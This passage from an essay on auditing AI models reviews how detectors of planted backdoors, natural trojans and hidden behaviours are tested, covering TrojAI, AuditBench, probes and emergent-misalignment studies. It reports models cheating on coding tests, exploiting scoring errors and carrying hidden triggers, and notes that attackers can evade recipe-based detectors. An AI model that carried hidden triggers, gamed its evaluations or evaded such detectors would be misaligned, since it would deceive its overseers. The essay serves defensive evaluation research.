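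As a direct test, the researchers searched for patches that would make each round 11 traffic-sign model misread a sign, with five attempts per model. In poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked nearly every time.

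Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans were a different class of attack and did not appear to distort the competition's results. That is reasonable for round 11, but only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by half of the detectors. The fifth round had 36 such models and would have given them more evidence about false positives. The result also doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues, who searched different models for more kinds of trigger.

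### Measuring a shortcut

Reese and colleagues also tried to measure shortcuts without searching for a patch. They take images of one class, such as military bases, and split them by some incidental feature, such as cloud cover. If the error rate is p in one group of n images and p′ in the other group of n′, and p* is the rate in both together, the score is

z = (p − p′) ÷ √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

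A score far from zero means the model's errors depend on the feature more than chance would explain. For military bases, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others gave a score of −14.3.

This is a good way to find features worth testing, but it doesn't show that changing the hour would change the answer. The calculation assumes that the incidental features are independent, and the hour of a satellite image may well be correlated with the region it shows. The researchers also tried many time windows and kept the one with the largest score, which exaggerates the result. They had not yet checked whether models with high scores trigger more false alarms.

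Much less is known about language models. TrojAI's study of natural trojans in them explains how a model might learn a harmful association from biased text, but its experiments used models with planted triggers. Attention to the trigger words was higher in the poisoned models than in a clean model. The study did not identify any natural trojans or measure how common they are.

The Gemma and Qwen behaviours that Kane and colleagues tested are better examples of untrained behaviour, although nobody has shown that they come from shortcuts. AuditBench may contain other examples, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base models already had. They warn that an investigating agent may report a real problem that is not in the answer key, and the agent would get no credit for it.

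### Is it an error to flag a natural trojan?

The flag is an error if the auditor wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, and a developer accused of planting a backdoor would have good reason to object. But if the auditor wants to know whether some trigger can make the model fail, the flag is correct, because the user needs protection from the trigger whether or not anyone planted it.

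Some false positives are wrong about both what a model does and what it was trained on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flags any model scoring higher than every clean model in a comparison set. Two other clean models exceeded this threshold, by 5% and 6%, because the researchers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The original test hadn't revealed this problem because all its clean models were trained with the same recipe. An auditor can distinguish such an error from a natural trojan by asking for the trigger and trying it.

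Counting natural trojans as positives also leaves a benchmark with no negatives if every ordinary model has at least one, as in Tao and colleagues' sample. Nobody could then calculate a false positive rate. To avoid this, benchmark designers would have to specify how large a trigger may be and how often it must work for a model to count as positive.

### Three ways to label a model

| Label | Which models count as positive | Main cost |
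|---|---|---|
| By intention | Those whose makers tried to train the behaviour | Counts failed training as behaviour and untrained behaviour as clean |
| By measured rate | Those that show the behaviour often enough in tests | Depends on the prompts, the judge and the threshold |
| By both | Those whose makers trained it and that also show it | Leaves out the models on which training and behaviour disagree |

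Labels by intention take almost no work, because the maker already has the training records. Measured labels take more, but much of that work may already be done. *How to Train Your Model Organism*, whose first requirement for an organism is that it reliably shows the behaviour, lists several earlier projects that reported how often their models did so. A benchmark could publish these rates beside the training labels.

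Labels based on measured behavior can also be wrong. In TrojAI's experiment with probes on language models, an input counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model gave the planted answer within the next 50 tokens. But some of the backdoors could put the answer anywhere later in the text, so an input whose answer began at the 60th token would have counted as negative. Such errors may explain part of the probes' lower AUC on those backdoors.

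A measured rate can also record the wrong property. For example, a false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed the publicly available model organisms used to study lie detection and auditing, and judged that none had good enough evidence of belief to test the lie detectors it considered. The makers of some had not tried to check what their models believed. One of the better checks showed that a model trained to exploit certain errors in a scoring system also exploited errors left out of its training.

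Requiring positives to have both the training and the behaviour removes most of the doubtful ones. TrojAI did roughly this with its official models, as did Kane and colleagues with AuditBench. But if the negatives have neither, the two labels again match on every model, so the benchmark can't show which one a detector tracks. Keeping the disputed models, with separate labels for training and behaviour, would let researchers compare a detector's scores against each.

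Measured labels are least reliable for behaviours that no test prompt elicits. Kane and colleagues' five organisms looked like their controls under ten attacks, so a benchmark based on those attacks would have labelled them harmless. Their makers knew otherwise because they had chosen the trigger. When a behaviour has been planted, testers can therefore improve the measurement by using the training records to choose their prompts.

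Nobody has such a record for a behaviour that arose by accident. If a model never shows the behaviour on 50 randomly chosen prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 6% on prompts of that kind. The rate could be higher on other kinds of prompt, so a negative label should state which prompts the tester tried and how many.

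## What study would show that a detector tracks the behaviour?

A study can show that a detector tracks the behaviour only if some of its test models have the behaviour without the usual training, or the reverse. Forensic researchers have long experience of choosing such cases, and much of what they learned applies to AI models.

### What carries over from forensics

A recipe-matched control is a model made by the same recipe as a positive example but without the behaviour. A detector that flags both models must be responding to something they have in common. These controls are the AI counterpart of the consecutively made tools that researchers use to test toolmark examiners.

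Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained controls of this kind in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost none of the misbehaviour.

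That gives 96 matched pairs, which would make a good test set for a detector. The two models in a pair still differ in their training answers, so a detector could tell them apart by recognising insecure code instead of misalignment. Researchers could check for this by fitting the detector to pairs from some datasets and testing it on pairs from datasets about other subjects. But every model went through supervised fine-tuning, so this test wouldn't establish whether a detector also works on models trained with DPO.

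A detector trained to separate two groups of models only indicates which group a new model resembles more, and an ordinary model may resemble neither. The test pool should therefore also include ordinary models fine-tuned for many other purposes.

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They want to find adapters that make an image generator produce child sexual abuse material, without generating any of it. As harmless stand-ins, they used adapters trained on synthetic pictures of adult, youth or child faces, and they trained a detector to tell the ages apart from the weights. They ran it on 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes and other unrelated subjects. It never gave any age a probability above 0.7, and its top choice averaged 0.37, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. A detector that had learned only to pick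 the nearest of the three groups could easily have assigned these unrelated adapters an age with high confidence.

### What does not carry over

Auditors can make a model with a known history, copy it exactly, change one thing and run both versions on the same input, so a study of AI detectors can directly test what causes errors. Toolmark examiners can fire a gun again but can't remake the same barrel with a sharper cutter, so forensic studies have mostly had to count errors and guess at their causes.

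Auditors also ask about a property that many models could have, while examiners ask about a source. The ideal trace for an auditor would appear in every model with the behaviour, so a trace unique to one model would be useless. The long argument over whether every tool is unique therefore has no real counterpart in auditing.

A detector's error rate applies only to the kinds of model that researchers tested, and future models may be trained by methods that nobody has invented yet. Toolmark examiners also meet unfamiliar tools, but they can usually make fresh marks with the suspect's tool. A developer may also try to hide a behaviour from a known detector, while a tool factory has no reason to disguise the marks its tools leave.

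### Crossing behaviour with recipe

The study uses a set of models in which behaviour and recipe vary independently. Suppose researchers use each of two recipes, P and Q, to make 50 models that have the behaviour and 50 that don't. They then run a detector trained on harmful P models and harmless Q models.

| | Recipe P: models flagged | Recipe Q: models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 48 of 50 (96%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
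| Without the behaviour | 47 of 50 (94%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

The detector is nearly useless for identifying the behaviour. Over all 200 models, its sensitivity is 52% and its false positive rate is 50%. Within either recipe, the behaviour raises the flag rate by only 2 percentage points, while switching from Q to P raises it by 88 points, whether or not the models have the behaviour. The usual comparison misses this because it uses only the P models with the behaviour and the Q models without it, which gives a sensitivity of 96% and a false positive rate of 6%.

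If the models are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −5 to +9 points for the effect of the behaviour and about 81 to 95 points for the effect of the recipe. The detector may have a slight ability to recognise the behaviour, or none.

Flag rates can hide a useful signal because they depend on the threshold. For example, if P models score 0.99 with the behaviour and 0.95 without it, a threshold of 0.5 flags them all. Researchers should therefore also calculate the AUC within each recipe. If it were high in both, the detector would be responding to something besides the recipe, and an auditor who knew a model's recipe could set a threshold for that recipe.

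An average over recipes can also hide differences between them. Another detector might flag 96% of the P models with the behaviour and 6% of the models in every other cell. The behaviour then raises the flag rate by 90 points for P and not at all for Q, so the average increase of 45 points is wrong for both. This detector detects the behaviour only when P produced it, though it does not flag models just because they were made with P.

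The cells mean little unless researchers measure what each model does before they run the detector. They could use criteria fixed in advance, like those of Kane and colleagues, and match the behaviour's frequency across recipes, as Szablewski and colleagues did.

Two hundred models is a large number for a big language model, but not for small adapters. Africa and colleagues trained about 4,730.

### Holding out whole recipes and base models

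Researchers could train a new detector on all four cells, so that the difference between P and Q would not help it identify the behaviour, but they still would not know how well it works on a third recipe. To find out, they can make models with several recipes, train the detector on all but one recipe, and test it on models from the left-out recipe, both with and without the behaviour. They can repeat this until each recipe has been left out once. The held-out models should also be trained on freshly generated data, because two recipes that use the same documents are not really separate.

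Base models are harder to hold out when a detector reads weights, because different architectures have weights of different shapes. Africa and colleagues' features come to 12,480 numbers for one image generator and 83,200 for another, so they fit a separate detector to each. Researchers can still hold out a base model while developing the method. They make every design choice on other base models, then fit a detector to the held-out one without further tuning.

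TrojAI's rules made such a test possible because, according to Reese and colleagues, an official entry had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models as well as score a single model. An auditor who relied on such a result would still need labelled examples for each new base model.

Some detectors avoid the problem because they need no labelled models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a trusted public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then search for prompts on which the two models still differ.

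The study tested its detector on 12 suspect models from several base families, made by several training methods, so that no single quirk of training could explain the results. It also used the same 518 groups of test prompts for every suspect, so a group that was odd in itself would have stood out in every model. Trigger prompts stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models.

That is a good range of models, but behaviour and training recipe do not vary independently. For example, the only model that cheated on coding tests was an OLMo model trained with reinforcement learning, and no OLMo model had similar training without the cheating. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can hardly separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the fact that this training took place on prompts about grading. Each result could be due to a different quirk of training, even if no single quirk explains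 them all.

They did include a control for another behaviour, censorship of political topics in Chinese models. When they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, prompts on those topics did not stand out. So chat training does not always cause the difference they found in the Chinese models. They do not claim that anyone installed it on purpose.

### Randomising the settings

A training recipe has too many settings to test every combination, so researchers can choose each model's settings at random, regardless of whether it is to have the behaviour. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors still worked when the architecture and source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. If the harmful models had more training than the harmless ones, such a detector could score well by detecting only that difference.

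Africa and colleagues provide a good example of randomised settings. They randomly chose the rank, learning rate and optimiser for each of the 957 adapters in their main benchmark. A classifier used the strongest output pattern in each layer's update to predict which of seven kinds of subject an adapter was trained on, with an average AUC of 0.976. The same features predicted the three settings about as well as guessing would, with scores of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43.

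They conclude that the features encode what an adapter learned, not how it was trained. This is slightly too strong, because they tested only those three settings, and all the adapters had the same basic kind of training. In a separate experiment, they compared 60 adapters that had learned a person's age openly with 60 that had learned it only behind a trigger word, with harmless pictures mixed in. The same features separated the two groups perfectly. The difference may be partly behavioural, since only the second group needs the trigger, but it could also come from the training.

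The benchmark also does not measure the adapters' behaviour. Its labels record which pictures each adapter was trained on, and the detection tests use no generated images. The researchers had a strong reason to avoid generating images of the material they ultimately want to detect, but with birds and textures they could have checked whether each adapter made the generator draw its subject, and included some adapters that had failed to learn.

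### Comparing the detector with simpler methods

To be worth using, a detector has to outperform a simple baseline. In the same benchmark, the overall size of the update in each layer alone gave an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.979 for the strongest output patterns. The patterns clearly add information, but reporting only the 0.979 would have hidden how well a crude measurement performs.

A common check on probes is to shuffle the labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces this check to Hewitt and Liang (2019), who trained probes on random labels and subtracted the result from the real score. If a probe does well even on random labels, its success on the real ones may only show how flexible it is. Africa and colleagues' classifier passed a similar check: its score fell to 0.50 when the labels were shuffled.

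Shuffling the labels cannot show that a detector relies on the training recipe, because it breaks the link between label and recipe as well as the link between label and behaviour. If all the harmful models and none of the harmless ones were trained with DPO, a detector that detected only DPO would score 1.00 on the real labels and about 0.50 on shuffled ones. A better baseline for this purpose is a classifier given only the training records, not the model. It gets every label right from the recipe in the usual comparison of harmful P models with harmless Q models, but can do no better than chance in the crossed design.

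Tests of detectors that score individual answers need decoys, which are harmless prompts containing false triggers. TrojAI's researchers trained probes to tell when a language model's backdoor was active. At the model's input layer, the probes did quite well when the harmless prompts contained no trigger-like words, probably because they could detect the trigger itself. When the researchers added false triggers to the harmless prompts, these probes performed no better than chance. Probes at deeper layers did about equally well with and without the decoys, with an average best AUC of 0.935. This is good evidence that the deeper layers represented more than the presence of unusual words.

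The baselines should also include plain prompting, in which an auditor asks the model about the behaviour, runs some test prompts and has another model read the answers. The comparison is fair only if both methods get similar amounts of time and numbers of queries. Prompting may well do better, as it did against the fine-tuned lie detectors described earlier. If the detector does better only on models that readily admit their behaviour, it is little help with models that don't, which are where an auditor most needs it.

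### Changing the behaviour and keeping the recipe

A crossed study compares different models. Researchers can get closer to the cause by taking one recipe and changing whether it produces the behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that could supply the models for such a study. The researchers fine-tuned a model on data that normally causes emergent misalignment, but blocked a small set of directions in its activations during training. None of its 2,100 answers was misaligned. When they trained on the same data but blocked an equal number of random directions, 27.5% of the answers were misaligned.

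A detector that tracks misalignment should score the first version low and the second high, while a detector that tracks the recipe should score both high. But blocking the chosen directions also seems to have stopped the first version from learning the narrow task. It followed the narrow training 0% of the time, compared with 89% for the second version. A detector could therefore separate the two by picking up whether the training had worked at all.

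It also helps to vary the behaviour by degrees. Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% child. The detector had not been trained on mixtures, but the probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces (rank correlation 0.94), so it responds to the amount of such training data and not only to the extremes. The experiment would be better evidence about behaviour if the researchers had also measured how often each adapter produced a child's face.

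Another of their results suggests that the detector does not measure the strength of the behaviour. When they multiplied the adapters' updates by 0.25 and by 4, the AUC stayed at 0.992. They rightly present this as resistance to tampering. It also follows from the mathematics, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number leaves the direction of its strongest pattern unchanged. If someone scaled an adapter down until it had no visible effect on the pictures, the detector would still give it the same score. That might suit a website that screens uploads, because a user could scale the adapter up again, but it would not suit an auditor who wants to know what the model does now.

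Haselhorst and colleagues saw something similar while training a backdoor. Prompts related to the trigger began to stand out within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger. This could be a useful early warning, but it could also mean that the method responds to any training on the subject. A control model trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers would help test that possibility.

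### Intervening on what a probe reads

With a probe, researchers can also work in the other direction, by changing the activations that the probe reads and seeing whether the behaviour changes. SIEVE, a published set of checks for safety probes, requires evidence of this kind before it calls a signal causal:

- The probe has to beat chance and simple statistics of the text on at least 50 held-out examples per class.
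- Adding the probe's direction to the activations has to change the behaviour more than adding random, unrelated or wrong-layer directions does, and a stronger push should have a larger effect.
- Removing the direction should weaken the behaviour more than removing a random direction does.
- Two independent judges have to agree on what counts as the behaviour.

If a study lacks some of this evidence, SIEVE reports that the evidence is insufficient and does not count the gap in the probe's favour.

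SIEVE's developer tried it on a direction already known to control whether a model refuses requests. The probe had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random one hardly changed it. Adding the direction raised refusals to 98%, but subtracting it worked no better than subtracting an unrelated direction, so it did not get SIEVE's strongest verdict. The checks can evidently detect a real signal, but they may be too strict.

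The developer's own probe, meant to detect whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it, did worse. Its AUC was 1.00, but the only difference between the two conditions was a tag in the prompt. Deleting the tag reduced the AUC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length reduced it only to 0.88. The developer concluded that the probe was detecting the tag rather than the model's belief.

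That conclusion may be right, but the test doesn't establish it. The tag was also the model's only reason to believe it was being monitored, so removing the tag should remove the belief too, and even a perfect probe would drop to 0.50. A fairer test would give the model the same information in other words, or keep the tag and tell the model to ignore it. The tag and the belief would then vary separately, as recipe and behaviour do in the crossed design.

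Removing a single direction is also an unreliable way to test a probe. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that a model may store the same information in several places. Suppose it keeps a value y in two positions, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first value leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second position. In Jiang's experiments with small models that tracked patterns in sequences, new probes recovered almost exactly the original accuracy, for example 0.988 compared with 0.987 originally. So neither a drop in the model's performance nor the absence of one proves whether the model needed the information.

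Jiang instead removed directions one after another until no linear probe could find the information. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Adding this step to SIEVE would make its removal test much more convincing, although it would not remove information that a linear probe cannot read.

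*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) rightly warns that a probe's statistically significant score doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In that study, one probe scored significantly above chance, but removing its direction had no effect on behaviour. Removing the direction of a more accurate probe lowered by 4.8 percentage points the share of answers that models changed. The same problem affects the first result, because the model may have kept a second copy of the information and used that instead.

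An auditor doesn't strictly need a causal signal, because a pattern that always accompanied the behaviour would make a good detector even if removing it didn't change the behaviour. A causal signal is preferable because it is more likely to keep working when the training recipe changes, but SIEVE doesn't test whether it does. SIEVE checks a finished probe only on the model and prompts it is given, and it can't detect whether someone chose the probe's layer using the same data that produced its score. The standards for probing research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also don't call for tests on models trained in another way, though they do call for control tasks, causal tests and stability across random seeds and data splits.

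### How many models, and how many are independent?

A perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of room for error. If a detector's true error rate is p, it gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an exact upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the error rate of a detector that made no errors:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
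|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row is the size of the test on which Paul's detector made no mistakes, which was eleven models. The second is the number of harmless adapters in the test of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' backdoor detector. Only harmless models count towards a bound on the false positive rate, so if just three of Paul's eleven were harmless, the bound would be 63%.

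The formula assumes independent cases, but models that share a base model or training data usually aren't independent. Reese and colleagues note that models fine-tuned from one source tend to have similar weights, which makes backdoors easier to find by comparing weights. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless model because of a trace left by its training data will probably flag others trained on the same data, as may have happened with the grocery reviews in TrojAI's fifth round.

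Suppose 300 harmless models come from ten datasets, with 30 models for each. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent models they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of models per dataset, and ρ measures how alike the detector's errors are within a dataset, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 models provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to roughly 7%. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as ten, and the bound is 26%. When a detector makes no errors, ρ can't be estimated from the results, so a study should report the number of base models, datasets and recipes it used as well as the number of models.

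The same arithmetic applies to recipes. A detector that works on all six held-out recipes could still fail on up to 39% of recipes. Even that limit assumes the six are a random sample of the recipes an auditor will meet, and researchers usually pick recipes they know. With a fixed budget, researchers would therefore learn more about new recipes by testing 20 recipes with ten models each than by testing two with 100 each, though they would learn less about each recipe tested.

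Researchers also have to keep related models in the same split when they divide the data. If two adapters share training documents and only one is in the detector's training set, the detector may recognise those documents when it scores the other.

### Sealed tests and plans made in advance

Developers can fit a detector to a test set without meaning to, by trying versions until one does well. If 50 useless versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed.

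TrojAI guarded against this with sequestered evaluation. Teams packaged each detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on hidden models without network access and returned the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the models to the teams would have let people solve cases by hand, when the aim was an automatic detector. Because teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and learn something from repeated scores, NIST held back a further set of models. In later rounds it also released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to encourage more general methods.

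Keeping a test's answers secret doesn't show whether a detector responds to the behaviour or to the training recipe. A separate group should therefore make the hidden models, using some recipes and at least one base model that the detector's developers have not seen, with matched controls for each.

Researchers should also publish their plan before they see any scores. It should state how they will measure the behaviour, where they will set the detector's threshold, which models they will exclude and what result would count as failure. Without one, the researchers in the worked example could report the two flattering cells and leave out the others. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes further by setting out in advance which claims the possible results would support and recording the wording as a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.

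A study plan should include a test of its measurement method. The researchers who blocked directions during training first ran a published misaligned model through their whole procedure. If fewer than 15% of its answers had counted as misaligned, they would have stopped, because their judge could not have detected a large reduction.

Preregistration won't rescue a poor design, however, and it did not rescue Paul's.

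### Inconclusive answers and repeated runs

A detector should be able to return "inconclusive" when a model is unlike any in the detector's training set. As in the firearm studies, researchers have to report these results for every cell, because leaving them out can make a poor detector look perfect.

The study should also count crashes and timeouts. When TrojAI's researchers analysed why detectors failed, they kept only detectors that had processed more than half of the models, so some evidently had not. If a detector tends to crash on large or unusual models, its score covers only the easier ones.

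Domingues and colleagues handle unclear results well when they measure behaviour. A language model grades each answer, and they look at the probabilities it assigns to the possible grades. If the model puts less than a quarter of its probability on a valid grade or on "refused", they leave the answer out of the main analysis and report it separately.

Some auditing methods use a language model as the investigator, and it may reach different conclusions about the same model from one run to the next. Researchers should run it several times on each model and report the results for each model separately. An overall success rate of 50% could mean that it always succeeds on half of the models and never on the rest, or that it succeeds half of the time on each. Repetition would help only in the second case, where five independent runs on a model would find the behaviour at least once 97% of the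 time.

Repeated runs also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each run has an independent 5% chance of one, five runs will produce at least one 23% of the time. The plan should therefore set how many runs must detect a behaviour before it counts as a finding. Sixteen runs on each of ten models still test only ten models, though they measure those ten more precisely.

Language models that grade the results also need checking. Haselhorst and colleagues used one model both to write their test prompts and to rate how relevant each group was to each backdoor, and they did not measure how closely another judge would have agreed. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different developers and calculated the change in behaviour separately for each judge before averaging.

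Agreement between judges can be hard to interpret when a behaviour is rare. In one of SIEVE's tests, two judges agreed on about 99% of answers, nearly all of which lacked the behaviour, but Cohen's kappa was close to zero. Kappa can be too harsh in such cases, so a study should also report the raw agreement and the number of answers judged to show the behaviour.

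## What can an auditor conclude about a single model?

Error rates describe how a detector performs over many models, but an auditor often has to judge just one. PCAST's requirement of validity as applied covers whether the auditor used the detector properly on that model. Even with proper use, the chance that a flagged model has the behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is, as well as on the error rates.

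Suppose 1 model in 100 has the behaviour, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 that have the behaviour and 99 of the 9,900 that do not. Only 95 of the 194 flags, or 49%, are correct, because models without the behaviour are so common that even a low false positive rate produces many false flags.

In this example, a flagged model has a 51% chance of being harmless, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. Lawyers call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy, because a prosecutor can make the same mistake about a chance match between a defendant and the evidence.

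The table shows how the same detector's results change with the base rate, the share of models that have the behaviour.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged model has the behaviour | Chance that an unflagged model has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.005% |

Nobody knows the base rate for most hidden behaviours, so an auditor should report the probability that a flag is correct under several plausible base rates. The false positive rate is also uncertain, and for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' backdoor detector it could be as high as 5.8%. At that false positive rate, with a sensitivity of 95% and a base rate of 1 in 100, only 14% of flags would be correct.

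### Which harmless models is the flag compared with?

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a flag separately from the base rate:

likelihood ratio = share of models with the behaviour that the detector flags ÷ share of models without it that the detector flags

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the first example the ratio is 95% ÷ 1% = 95. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 95 to 99, which is a probability of 49%, as before.

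A detector's likelihood ratio depends on which harmless models the auditor uses for comparison, because the denominator is the share of those models that the detector flags. The detector in the crossed design flagged 96% of the models that had the behaviour and came from recipe P. The table compares that figure with the percentages flagged in three groups of harmless models. The 1% for ordinary chat models is an assumption.

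| Harmless models used for comparison | Share flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the behaviour after a flag, if it was 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 1% | 96 | 49% |
| Models made with recipe Q | 6% | 16 | 14% |
| Models made with recipe P | 94% | 1.02 | 1.02% |

The right group is the one that matches everything the auditor already knows about the model. If the developer documents that the model came from recipe P, the last row applies and the flag is uninformative. Similarly, the marks in the burglary example could not distinguish two screwdrivers from the same batch.

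An auditor who does not know a model's recipe has to average over the recipes it could have come from. Suppose 5% of the harmless models in a repository come from recipe P and the rest from Q. The detector flags 10.4% of the harmless models. If 80% of harmful models come from P, it flags 78.4% of the harmful models, and the likelihood ratio is 7.5. If only 5% of harmful models come from P, the ratio falls to 1.2. A detector that recognises a recipe is therefore useful only to the extent that people who make harmful models prefer that recipe, and its test scores don't measure that preference.

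### Is a trace of harmful training enough?

Auditors could treat traces of harmful training as sufficient reason to investigate or reject a model. The best argument for this is that the worst behaviours may never appear in a test, as with the model organisms Kane and colleagues trained. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one of several layers of defence, partly because no organisation can fully vet the public data and models it builds on. They also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty. A buyer who learns that someone once poisoned a model therefore has reason to worry even if the model now behaves well.

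The opposing argument is that this policy penalises developers of harmless models while missing harmful models made in other ways. Training a model to warn people about risky investments may leave the same trace as training it to recommend them. A developer accused on the basis of that trace would have no good way to respond, because nobody can prove that a model has no trigger. An attacker who learns which training recipe the detector catches can switch to another. The policy also misses natural backdoors, which nobody planted.

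Much of this disagreement is about the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model is harmful, C the cost of acting against a harmless model and L the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and not acting has an expected cost of p × L, so acting is cheaper when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

A company choosing between several equally good adapters loses little by rejecting one. If using a harmful adapter would be 20 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the company should reject any adapter with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. A website that publicly accuses a developer of planting a backdoor could do serious damage if wrong. If the website considers a false accusation nine times as bad as missing a guilty developer, it should be more than 90% sure before making the accusation. In the earlier example of risky financial advice, a perfect trace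 of the training subject left a 22.5% chance that the model gave such advice. That chance would be high enough for the company to reject the adapter but too low for the website to accuse the developer.

Provenance evidence therefore suits low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as which models to examine first or which of several substitutes to use. It does not suit decisions to sanction a developer, and the absence of a trace is a poor basis for certifying a model as safe. Even for a low-stakes decision, finding a trace has to raise the auditor's estimate of the chance of harm. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.02 leaves an estimated 1% chance of harm at about 1%, well below the company's threshold.

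An investigator can also need to establish provenance itself. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Everyone can see the behaviour, but they dispute whether it came from poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document store, instructions hidden in an input, a model update or weak controls on transactions. The model's supplier can examine its weights and training data. The firm that deployed it has logs and prompts but no weights, and an outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the regulator's findings deserve the least confidence. That is right for findings about the cause, but less so for findings about behaviour, because a properly recorded harmful answer is direct evidence of what the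 system did.

### Confirming a flag with a second method

A flag is much more useful if a different kind of test can confirm it. TrojAI's teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful method. An auditor can combine them by screening every model's weights and searching for a trigger only in the models that the screen flags.

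In the first example, the screen flags 194 of the 10,000 models. Suppose the search then finds a working trigger in 80% of the harmful models and 2% of the harmless ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the screen's. It confirms 76 of the 95 correct flags and about two of the 99 false ones, so about 97% of the confirmed flags are right. But sensitivity falls, because the two stages together catch 76 of the 100 harmful models instead of 95.

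The gain depends on the second test making different mistakes. Suppose the auditor instead uses another weight classifier, trained on the same adapters, which flags 80% of the models that the first one flagged, both harmful and harmless. It would confirm 76 correct flags and 79 false ones, so still only 49% of the flags would be right, even though two detectors agreed on them. Variety also helped in TrojAI, where combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team, although their results on held-back models were mixed.

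A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a second score because anyone can test it. If a model writes insecure code in 46 of 50 attempts with a phrase and in one of 50 without it, the detector's error rate hardly matters. But a long enough search may find some damaging input for almost any model. The auditor should run the same search on harmless models made by the same recipe to learn how short and how reliable a trigger has to be to be unusual. Even a working trigger does not show whether anyone planted it.

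The second stage of an audit cannot catch harmful models that the screen fails to flag. The detector in the crossed design flagged only 8% of the harmful models made with recipe Q, so even a perfect second stage would miss 92% of them. An auditor can check for missed models by also searching a random sample of unflagged ones. If 100 of 10,000 models were harmful and the screen missed 92 of them, a search of 500 unflagged models would find about four. If the screen missed only five, the search would probably find none.

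### When the detector raises no flag

A missing flag also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful models that go unflagged divided by the share of harmless models that go unflagged. For the first detector, this is 5% ÷ 99%, or about 0.05, which lowers a 1% chance that the model is harmful to 0.05%. For the crossed-design detector and a model made with recipe Q, the ratio is 92% ÷ 94%, or about 0.98, so the chance stays at about 1%.

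When a detector does not flag a model, an auditor can report that result and how often the detector misses the behaviour in models made the same way. If nobody has tested the detector on such models, the auditor should say that the result is uninformative. An auditor who tests the model's answers can also report how rare the behaviour is on the kinds of prompt tested.

The auditor cannot conclude from either result that the model has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues count cryptographically secure backdoors among the attacks that future defences will have to address. Designers of these backdoors use cryptography to hide them even from someone who has the model's weights.

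### What courts let toolmark examiners say

Courts have had to decide how strongly an expert may word a conclusion about a single gun. The leading recent ruling is *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (Fader, 2023), which the state's supreme court decided 4–3.

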